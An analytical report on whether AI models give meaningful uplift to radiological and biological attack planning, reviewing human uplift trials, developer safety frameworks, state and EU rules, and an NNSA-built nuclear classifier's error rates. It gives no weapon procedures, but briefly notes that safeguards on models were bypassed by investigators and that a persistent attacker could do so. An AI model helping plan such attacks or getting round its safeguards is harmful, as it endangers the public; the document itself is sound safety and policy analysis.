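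Technical experts gave radiological plans written with the model from the start a 28% chance of delivery, compared with 17% for revised plans. Operational experts favored the revised plans, giving them 28% and the plans written from the start 21%. People who had already settled on an approach may have been reluctant to change its science, even when the model could have suggested something better. But different people wrote the two sets of plans, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

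In their summary, the researchers report "confirmed material uplift" in the radiological domain, but in a table comparing the trial with earlier studies, they describe the radiological result as "slightly above" threshold and the overall result as below it. The 23% estimate is more than three times the 7% threshold, so "slightly" probably refers to the gain over the control group. If it does, the model's help only just counted as material.

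The conclusion "below threshold overall" is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the trial. The researchers decided in advance that a model provides uplift if it passes all their tests, and the radiological results passed every one. They also argue that each field needs its own assessment because results in one don't predict results in another. Reassuring results in three fields don't offset a worrying result in another, because an attacker needs only one weapon.

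The negative results for the other fields are weaker evidence than they look. As an invented example, suppose that scores in two groups of 45 people typically vary by two points around the average, and that researchers correct for ten measures. A model that truly raised scores by one point, just enough to count as material, would produce a statistically significant result only about a third of the time. The trial could easily have missed gains of that size in chemistry or biology. It is therefore stronger evidence that the model helped with radiological plans than that it helped more with those plans than with plans in other fields.

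The six-hour session also makes the measured uplift harder to interpret. A model that finds and organises information quickly will improve a plan written in an afternoon, even if a person with a search engine could write an equally good one in three weeks. Some of the uplift could therefore be saved time, and faster planning does little for a plotter who still has to look for material. The researchers reminded the experts that a real attacker might have weeks or months. But people with that much time could also ask the model many more questions. To find out how time affects the uplift, researchers would have to give both groups more of it and see whether the gap closes.

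### Why might radiological plans benefit most?

The researchers offer only a general explanation, which is that a model's abilities interact with how knowledge is organised in each field. They add that general benchmarks can't predict the outcome. Amazon's earlier evaluations support the point about benchmarks, because their automated tests probably wouldn't have revealed a radiological problem.

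*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon assessed an earlier model. The benchmarks covered biology and chemistry, but the expert tests covered only biology. Nemesys put 120 biology prompts to Nova Premier, and three experts scored each answer. The model refused 17% of the prompts outright and partly deflected another 18%. It answered 78 directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. The direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness.

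Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold for biology. The exercise tested what the model would write, but it didn't measure uplift because no one attempted the same tasks without the model. Krishna and colleagues called the analysis exploratory and promised more rigorous tests for later models.

Amazon then ran a much larger study for its next report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026). The automated tests again covered only biology and chemistry, and Nova 2.0 Lite scored about the same as Nova Premier on most of them. On a difficult test of virology troubleshooting it scored 29%, while expert virologists with internet access average about 22%. Someone looking only at these benchmarks would have expected any problems to come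 from biology.

Nemesys then ran an uplift study of Nova 2.0 Lite with nearly 800 participants. It judged the model to be below the overall CBRN threshold but found a "meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological field, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of attack plans. The model stayed below the threshold in biology, chemistry and the nuclear field.

As in the July result, the same firm found the same kind of improvement in the same field, and the companies called the overall result below threshold. The two publications may describe the same model, but neither establishes that. The participant numbers differ, and the July trial's model is undisclosed. If these were two separate studies, the second repeated a surprising result, which would make it much more credible. Until Amazon clarifies this, the cautious approach is to treat them as a single finding reported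 twice.

The Nova 2.0 Lite report also suggests a possible reason why radiological plans might benefit more. Krishna and colleagues write that the results in the other three fields confirmed the effectiveness of Amazon's existing safety systems, which implies that those systems were active during the study. If developers have put more effort into making models refuse dangerous biology and chemistry questions, a model could seem most helpful with radiological plans because it refuses fewer of those questions. The difference between fields would then reflect past safety priorities, not that radiological planning is especially easy to teach. Neither publication tests this explanation, but a study could test it by running the same model with and without safeguards in every field.

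### What Amazon changed

To address the radiological problem before releasing the model from the July trial more widely, the company added examples of the risky requests to the model's training so that it would learn not to help with them. The company also updated the system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. The researchers then repeated the test and report that the model "no longer exceeded the pre-specified thresholds". For Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon strengthened its filters and its monitoring of relevant topics.

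The researchers' statement doesn't make clear how far the estimates fell. It could mean that plans written with the modified model fell below a 7% chance of delivery. People with only the internet would then probably score below 7% too, because people with the modified model could still use the internet. In that case, the original model would have more than tripled the estimated chance of delivery, which would be a large effect. The statement could also mean that only the gain over the control group fell below the threshold, in which case the original effect could have been small.

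A successful retest also means something different from a low initial score. Amazon's framework separates tests of a model's maximum capability from tests of its safeguards, and the retest is the second type. It indicates that ordinary participants got less help from the modified model, which is useful because many would-be attackers are unlikely to be skilled at getting around safeguards. But the model may still have the knowledge, and a persistent attacker might get past the safeguards, as GAO's investigators did with other companies' models.

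Amazon was preparing to release the model, so it had reasons to want a good result from the retest. The original finding is easier to trust in this respect, because a company has little to gain from reporting that its own model improved people's plans for a radiological attack.

### What the trial means for the bottleneck argument

The scores for individual steps are weak evidence about whether material is the binding constraint, because the experts graded the steps after acquisition as if the attacker already had the material. The AI model could have raised those scores even if nobody could ever obtain any. This is a sensible way to grade plans, and it produces the kind of number used in the product model. But a higher score on one step doesn't mean an equal rise in the risk of an attack.

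The experts' reasons for finding uplift were mainly technical, so they also leave the constraint in place. The operational experts were responsible for judging dealings with sellers, guards or officials, but the researchers' account of the radiological result emphasises the science. That account therefore fits the bottleneck argument's premise that AI helps mainly by providing information.

The estimates for whole plans are harder to reconcile with the bottleneck argument. A plan can't succeed more often than its hardest step. If the experts accounted for every step, their average estimate of a 23% chance of delivery implies that they gave a lone novice with little money, on average, at least a 23% chance of getting the material. Someone who believes material is the bottleneck would expect a far lower figure.

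Either radioactive material is much easier to get than the bottleneck argument assumes, or the experts overestimated the plans' chances. The second explanation fits the historical record better, since so few radiological plots have led to use. People also tend to overestimate the chance that a long series of steps will all succeed. A seven-step plan needs roughly an 80% chance at each step to have a 21% chance overall. The experts had also just graded every step on the assumption that the earlier ones had worked, and some may have kept that assumption when they judged the whole plan.

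Researchers could check this by multiplying each expert's estimates for the individual steps and comparing the product with that expert's estimate for the whole plan. If the whole-plan estimates are consistently higher, the experts gave the material too little weight. If the two estimates match, the bottleneck argument has a more serious problem, because specialists who considered each step separately would still think a novice has a fair chance.

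The argument is strongest if people who obtain material could get enough know-how without AI, and the trial does weaken that part of it. Participants with the model wrote materially better plans than the control participants, who had six hours, the internet and some relevant education. So either the public information was insufficient for people at their level, or they couldn't find and use it in the time they had, and AI could help in both cases.

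A gain in percentage points is hard to convert into a change in risk without knowing the starting point, because the same gain multiplies the risk far more when the chance of completing a step is low. Accuracy and completeness scores are even harder to convert, because a more complete plan isn't necessarily more likely to work.

The results also apply to a narrow group, since the radiological part excluded both complete beginners and physics graduates. People who work with strong radioactive sources may have more training than the participants, and access is least likely to be an obstacle for them. The trial included nobody who could show whether the model would offer such people less, because they already know the science, or would help them with parts of a plan that their job never taught them.

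No one tried to carry out any of the plans. The researchers call this an unavoidable limit of such work and want better substitutes for real attempts. They also expect to revise their scoring and thresholds as models improve, and suggest using AI for some of the grading because experts are expensive. Cheaper grading would allow larger trials, but it wouldn't show whether someone who writes a better plan can carry it out. A participant can copy an accurate instruction into a plan without understanding it, and an expert who sees only the plan will give it full marks.

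## Evidence from biology and how far it carries over

Most human trials of AI uplift concern biology, so analysts often use them to assess other weapons. Besides grading plans, biology researchers have had people work in a laboratory and checked what they produced. These trials can show how much of a model's help on paper also helps in practice. But growing an organism and obtaining a radioactive source are very different problems, so the size of the effect may not be the same for dirty bombs.

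### The first trials found little

In 2024 two organisations tested whether language models helped people plan a biological attack, and neither found a significant effect. RAND (2024) had 15 small teams write plans, some with a model and the internet and others with the internet alone. The plans from both groups were about equally viable, and RAND concluded that models did not substantially increase the risk from attack planning. It recommended that later tests use more models and more people to detect smaller effects.

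OpenAI's study had 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI called the uplift mild at most. The RAND teams used public models, which sometimes refused to answer, so their test was closer to what most attackers would experience. OpenAI supplied a research version with fewer safeguards, which reveals more of the information the model can provide.

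At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed the evidence and concluded that public models did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with the internet. In a point close to the bottleneck argument, it added that information is only one part of the chain, because someone must make and release a biological agent before anyone is harmed.

The conclusion about models soon needed retesting. By early 2025 an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. This raised the question of whether a novice could use that ability.

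### Larger gains on paper

In 2025 Anthropic had novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. Each group had only eight to ten people, so one or two unusually able participants could have shifted the result considerably. The result still contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards.

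Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) later tested a wider range of skills in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds answered many questions, alternating between using AI and using the internet alone. The other 47 could program and had a scientific or technical background, and each typically did one task, either with AI or with the internet alone. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

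Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. Odds compare successes with failures, so a 20% success rate means odds of one to four. The accuracy figures themselves imply a roughly 3.5-fold increase, which is still large.

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets that both groups answered. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result doesn't mean that the novices had become experts. Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. On one set, the best model scored 49% and the novices with AI scored 25%, so the novices failed to use much of what the models could offer.

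AI didn't help on one long virology task, where novices with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. Both groups had the main scientific paper on the subject, and the researchers suspect that this made the task a reading exercise rather than a search for information. If so, part of AI's advantage on other tasks came from finding the right source, and someone who already had that source would gain less from AI. The evidence for this is thin because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

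The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar gain in writing protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The institute doesn't give the success rates. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, the rate with AI would be 54%, or 2.7 times as high.

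### Smaller gains in the laboratory

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used ChatGPT and the internet, and five used only the internet. All ten attempted a common three-day procedure. Three of the five with ChatGPT completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

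If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour about a quarter of the time. Allowing a second attempt raised the AI group's total to four. The researchers give the other group's total as three, but the individual attempts they describe add up to two. Specialists also helped people who got stuck, so the results are weak evidence of what a novice could do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the study as a pilot.

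*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. A randomly chosen half could use the leading AI models of the time in addition to the internet, with the developers' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five laboratory tasks related to virology. They received training in safety and in using language models, but none in the laboratory work. They could repeat a task as often as they liked, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

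The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With two more successes, the AI group would have come out ahead. Active Site, which ran the trial, similarly notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that when only about 6% of people succeed, one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

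The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it. The top of that range is well below the ratio of 5 that Vaccaro and colleagues would find worrying. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect under its own conditions, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

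The intermediate results favour AI. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On one basic task, the AI group finished about six days sooner, and 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

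That estimate is less reliable than one from a planned analysis, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The lead at 21 steps is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step must have completed the earlier ones. A few good participants can therefore put their group ahead at many steps.

| Trial | People | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
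|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 15 teams | Planning an attack | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Planning an attack | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 per group | Planning to acquire a weapon | 2.53 times the score |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology problems at a computer | Over 17% accuracy, against about 5% |
| UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | Writing a protocol | 4.7 times the odds of success |
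| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | One laboratory procedure | 3 of 5 finished at first attempt, against 1 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% finished all three, against 6.6% |

The recent gains on paper are larger than the gains in the one sizeable laboratory trial, but the headline figures exaggerate the gap. The 4.16 from the computer-based study compares odds, while the 1.4 from the laboratory compares success rates, so the two figures can't be compared directly. For example, on the basic laboratory task, AI raised the success rate 1.25-fold but the odds of success about 1.8-fold. Comparing success rates in both studies gives roughly 3.5 on paper and 1.4 in the laboratory. The two studies also used different people and tasks, so even these figures can't show exactly how much of AI's help is lost between paper and laboratory work.

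### Why the help shrank

Some of the necessary skill may be tacit. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Written advice also fails when it doesn't match the equipment. In early preparations for the Los Alamos study, ChatGPT's instructions to volunteers included pressing a red button that their machines didn't have.

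Bad advice was another obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, re-examined a task in which participants selected components on a computer and then combined them by hand. In the original analysis, only 12 of the 56 people in the AI group who had requested the right components completed the task, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main problem.

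The participants' notebooks, however, showed that many had requested several components and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right components and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose badly may also have been clumsier in the laboratory. Still, better advice might have doubled the number of successes, though more than half of the participants would have failed for other reasons.

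Novices may also have used the models poorly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. The AI group's confidence that AI was helping fell over the eight weeks, while people in the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. But people who used the models more did no better on the basic task, so more use alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

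Finally, the trial was too small for such difficult tasks. The researchers planned it assuming that 19% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. So few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Specialists and experienced forecasters were also too optimistic, expecting 12% and 27%.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different forecasts. Better models would remove many of the errors in advice, and practice would help people who use the tools badly. Lack of tacit knowledge is likely to remain an obstacle for longer, perhaps until a model can watch someone work and correct them. If the trial missed a moderate effect, AI was already helping novices in 2025.

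### Is tacit knowledge a weak barrier?

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments underestimate how much a model can help because they wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. RAND published the paper less than two years after its own team trial had found no significant uplift.

One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They also cite past attempts to write down the steps for producing viruses. If people can put the necessary skill into words, a language model can pass it on.

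The Norwegian case shows that one determined person could learn a difficult process without the usual training. It doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and it involved chemistry rather than biology. He also managed without a chatbot. If written sources were enough for him, tacit knowledge was a weaker barrier than many had assumed, but AI would have had less to add.

In the laboratory trial, more than half of the people without AI completed the basic task, although the researchers had expected tacit knowledge to make it hard for beginners. But only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that even people who made the right choices on the computer usually failed at the practical stage. Brent and McKelvey are therefore right that an assessment shouldn't take the barrier for granted, but the trial doesn't support treating it as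 negligible.

Their argument is awkward for anyone who expects both scarce material and tacit knowledge to stop a dirty bomb attack. If tacit knowledge turns out to be a weak barrier, that expectation has to rest more on the material being scarce.

### Newer models

The participants in the 2025 trial used models that are now well out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. That is reasonable, but better answers from newer models don't show what a novice would have done with them.

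Anthropic has tested how much later models help people with doctorates in biology. In a planning task, participants using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those using only the internet. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, participants averaged 64% with the model and 37% without it, a ratio of about 1.7. No plan was fully viable. These ratios are lower than the 2.53 for novices using Claude Opus 4, but they don't show that newer models help less, because the experts started from a higher level. When the control group averages 37%, even a perfect score is only 2.7 times as high.

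The UK AI Security Institute reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures and mentions no comparison group for these tasks, so the size of the uplift is unknown. The link between use and success may also reflect persistence, since persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work. This link is hard to reconcile with the 2025 trial, where heavier use didn't predict success, but the tasks and models may have differed.

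*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, September 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 points in real research projects and asked them to choose the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though a one-sentence hint could show that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist might supply such a hint without noticing, but a novice wouldn't know it was missing. But the scoring depends on what the laboratory actually decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice.

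### Living organisms and radioactive sources

Romero-Severson and colleagues contrast biological threats with radiological and nuclear ones. They write that people can produce biological agents with common laboratory equipment and modest resources, so skill is one of the main barriers. Organisms also reproduce, so a small quantity can become a large one. A radioactive source only gets weaker with time, and its owner can't grow more of it, however skilled they are. Someone who learns more biology may therefore need less from a supplier, which isn't true of someone who learns more about radiation.

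The bottleneck debate also exists in biology, where critics say that equipment and supplies are the true bottleneck. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge, replies that automation and outsourcing could make these easier to get, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around the obstacles. It adds that knowledge of more dangerous threats increases the risk even if the obstacles remain.

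The first reply doesn't carry over to radioactive sources, because laboratory robots can't make them. The second resembles the Frontier Model Forum's point that AI might help people plan their way past barriers. The third, about expected harm, is weaker for a dirty bomb because better knowledge can't turn local contamination into an epidemic.

The laboratory trial can't settle how much access to material matters, because Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials. That was sensible for a study of laboratory skill, but it removed the step of obtaining the materials, on which the bottleneck argument depends.

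Skill is probably a smaller part of the difficulty for a crude dirty bomb than for a biological weapon. A tutor would therefore have less to teach, but an attacker who had the material might also lose less of a good plan's benefit through lack of practice. Amazon measured a radiological uplift of 3.5, and the biology trials are no reason to reduce it by the same proportion, to 1.4.

The benefit of AI also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose that AI doubles a novice's chance of success on each attempt from 10% to 20%. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of succeeding at least once rises from 65% to 89%, a ratio of only 1.4. The 2025 trial allowed unlimited attempts, so it may have understated the benefit to someone with only one. However, a plotter with one source may not get a second attempt in which to apply a tutor's corrections.

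The worst outcomes also differ enormously. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts conventional weapons, whose effects are local, with engineered pathogens, which can reproduce and spread around the world. A dirty bomb is much closer to a conventional weapon in this respect. If a biological attack would do 10,000 times as much harm as a dirty bomb (an invented figure), then adding 0.01 percentage points to the biological attack's chance of success would add as much expected harm as raising the dirty bomb's chance from zero to 100%. A developer can therefore reasonably worry about a small uplift in biology and tolerate the same uplift for dirty bombs.

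### What a radiological trial could borrow

The methods of the biology trials carry over to dirty bombs better than their results do. Researchers could use harmless tasks to test whether people can follow technical advice and notice when it is wrong. Romero-Severson and colleagues insist that no likely mistake by a participant should create a hazard, which rules out real radioactive sources. They also recommend dividing the work into separate parts, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. Researchers can then see where AI helps even if almost nobody finishes every part.

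The same researchers think that uplift studies should focus on detailed observation and give up on statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary so much. That advice suits a study of ten people, but Hong and colleagues had 153 and could at least rule out a very large effect on their main outcome, which observation alone could not have done. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues needed the notebooks and chat transcripts to find out why people had failed, so a good trial should collect both kinds of evidence.

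Researchers should also run a pilot to find out how many people succeed without AI. If nearly everyone does, AI can add little, and if hardly anyone does, the trial must be very large to detect an effect. Specialists misjudged the biology tasks even with decades of laboratory research to draw on, and expert guesses about the baseline could easily be worse for radiological tasks, where nobody has run a comparable trial.

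Timing is harder to fix. According to METR, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new leading models came out while it was under way. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers can run on every model. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate what AI can do in the real world. They may understate it if participants are slow to learn how to use a model well, or if other people later build tools that make it more useful. But they may also overstate it, because participants get a working laboratory and don't have to work in secret, advantages that a plotter with a radioactive source would not have.

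## How developers and governments judge radiological risk

Human trials are too slow and expensive to repeat for every weapon and every new model, so AI developers must choose which weapons to test for. OpenAI and Anthropic concentrate on biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI defends that choice partly with a version of the bottleneck argument.

### OpenAI's changing categories

In 2023 OpenAI's first safety framework tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a single category. Nine radiological and nuclear experts helped the company evaluate its o1 model in 2024, but they used no classified information. This limited what they could check about nuclear weapons, whose design is secret, but mattered less for dirty bombs, which depend much less on secret knowledge.

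OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* split the group in April 2025. Biological and chemical weapons stayed a "tracked category", meaning OpenAI measures a model's abilities before release and requires strong safeguards before releasing one that crosses a set threshold. "Nuclear and Radiological" became a "research category", for which OpenAI studies the threat and develops tests but has no such threshold. If a model is found to give meaningful help with a radiological weapon, OpenAI plans to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government.

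OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, again groups all four kinds of weapon together. Its definition of CBRN risk is broad enough to include help with acquiring materials, the step at the centre of the bottleneck argument, but the tiers OpenAI uses to rate models are narrower. A model reaches the second of three tiers if it helps novices create "known biological or chemical threats". It reaches the third if it helps experts develop highly dangerous new threats, with a new biological agent as the example, or if it can produce a biological threat without human help. A model that gave a novice excellent advice on a dirty bomb would fit neither description.

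In discussing "nuclear and radiological threats", OpenAI explains that building a working nuclear weapon requires considerable, classified expertise and that an attacker would face physical barriers such as access to fissile material. Neither obstacle applies to a dirty bomb. OpenAI says it will keep developing threat models for both kinds of threat.

OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule out that it has. This is a sensible precaution when tests are imperfect, but it gives no protection here because the missing tier leaves no threshold to cross.

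### Which criterion does a dirty bomb fail?

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The last column of the table is an assessment based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Criterion | What it requires | Does a dirty bomb meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from AI to severe harm | Partly: there is a path to an attack, but probably not to harm on this scale |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Partly: researchers can grade plans but not attacks |
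| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Probably not |
| Net new | An outcome that this attacker could not achieve at this scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Depends on the attacker |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or that nobody can feasibly repair | Yes, because the disruption is immediate |

In its general description of research categories, OpenAI says that some need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, which points to the second criterion. That was a fair description of radiological risk in April 2025, when nobody had published a trial. It has been less convincing since Amazon measured radiological uplift in 2026, although graded plans are still very different from actual attacks.

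Severity is the harder criterion to meet. Even the large dirty bomb that GAO assumed in its 2019 audit, with up to $30 billion in costs and about 1,500 deaths from the evacuation, falls short of OpenAI's severity threshold. A dirty bomb could therefore fail OpenAI's criteria even if radioactive material were easy to get, which makes severity a sounder reason for giving it a low priority than the one about fissile material.

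The "net new" criterion is harder to apply because an outcome might be new for a novice but not for a trained engineer with access to material, who might have built a crude device in 2021 without AI. Fixing the baseline at 2021 keeps the standard from weakening as AI spreads. If OpenAI compared each model with whatever people could already use, a series of small improvements could add up to a large one without any single model reaching the threshold.

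### What other developers test

Anthropic later narrowed its policy in a similar way. Its earlier policy had thresholds for CBRN weapons, but the only weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect in February, are for chemical and biological weapons. The change log doesn't mention this difference. Anthropic (2026) describes three further revisions up to May, none of which restored a radiological or nuclear threshold.

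In line with the policy, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks) reports Anthropic's weapons tests under the heading "CB evaluations", for chemical and biological. Some of the findings could still apply to dirty bombs. Expert testers found the model very strong at choosing scenarios, logistics and operational tradecraft, none of which is specific to biology. They also found that it presented over-optimistic plans and sometimes guessed at figures. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors, so a novice planning any kind of attack would be more likely to miss them.

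Small panels can disagree widely. In the same card, two of the chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero out of four. OpenAI's panel of nine was larger, but one or two ratings that far from the rest could still shift its average noticeably.

A CBRN section may not include tests for all four kinds of weapon. The one in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 focused on biological threats, with tests of virology, DNA screening and planning to acquire a biological weapon. Such a section can cover biology thoroughly without giving any information about dirty bombs.

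METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The frameworks group weapons differently. In the 2025 versions, Google DeepMind treated CBRN as one domain, while Meta covered only chemical and biological weapons. Amazon also names CBRN as a group, but it had each field tested separately and the results published. The separate tests revealed its problem with radiological plans.

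### How much harm the laws count

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a summary of their risk assessments before they release powerful new models. According to Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and face fines if they break their own commitments. The catastrophic risks listed in the law include a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

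It also counts much smaller disasters than the companies' voluntary policies do.

| Standard | Harm that counts |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary policy | Generally the most extreme, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems |
| OpenAI's voluntary policy | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| California's law | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |

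GAO's large dirty bomb would not meet the first two standards but would probably meet the third, if contamination counts as property damage. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether dirty bombs are a "catastrophic" risk therefore comes from different definitions of the word. A company can reasonably leave dirty bombs out of a policy on threats to civilisation and still have a legal duty to assess them.

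This explains why the companies keep two sets of documents. Anthropic covers radiological and nuclear threats in a separate framework, which it published to comply with the Californian law, and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice. Someone who read only the voluntary policy would conclude that Anthropic had stopped covering radiological risk altogether.

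The Californian law mainly requires disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law does not require a developer who finds a catastrophic risk to reduce it. Supporters can answer that the state can penalise a company for breaking promises in its own framework, but this helps only if those promises are strong. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Several companies have rewritten their frameworks since.

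The EU's code of practice requires more of developers, who have to analyse each of four main risks (CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control), decide whether it is acceptable and reduce it if it isn't. METR (2025) based a template for company frameworks mainly on the code's safety chapter. OpenAI's 2026 framework uses the same four risks as headings.

The law and the code both refer to CBRN as a group, and neither requires developers to assess radiological risk separately. A developer may therefore be able to satisfy them with an assessment that is almost entirely about biology. A regulator who wanted to know about dirty bombs would have to ask specifically for radiological results.

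### A classifier for nuclear conversations

Anthropic has worked on nuclear risk with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Government experts began testing Anthropic's models in a secure environment in 2024. Wendin Smith, an NNSA official, told Axios that year that national security required testing whether AI could produce outputs posing "nuclear or radiological risks". The testers may therefore have looked at dirty bombs, but Anthropic's account of the work includes no test results.

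After a year of testing, the two organisations built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic describes the process:

1. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that separate questions about developing nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed it to share the list with the company.
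2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic generated artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

There were more than 300 of these prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic generated them to avoid showing the government its users' conversations. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, which was widely reported as 96%.

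### What 96% accuracy leaves unknown

Every error was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed. If errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones, then about 73% of the test prompts were concerning (0.038 ÷ 0.052), whereas almost none are in real use. If one nuclear conversation in 100,000 were dangerous, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate while missing every dangerous conversation.

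Because real misuse is so rare, the rate of false alarms matters more than overall accuracy. The classifier raised no false alarms in the test, but only about 80 of the 300 prompts were harmless, so the result is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. Even at a rate of 1%, false alarms would far outnumber the few real cases.

The classifier did produce false alarms when Anthropic began running it on a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. This supports Anthropic's view that safeguards work better in combination, but Anthropic did not report the number of false alarms.

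The number of missed cases is harder still to find out. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught the company's own testers, who didn't know it was running. But those testers were using deliberately concerning prompts, and a real plotter might be less obvious. To measure misses directly, someone would have to read a random sample of the conversations the classifier did not flag. If one conversation in 100,000 were dangerous, a sample of 10,000 would have a 90% chance of containing none, even if the classifier missed every dangerous conversation.

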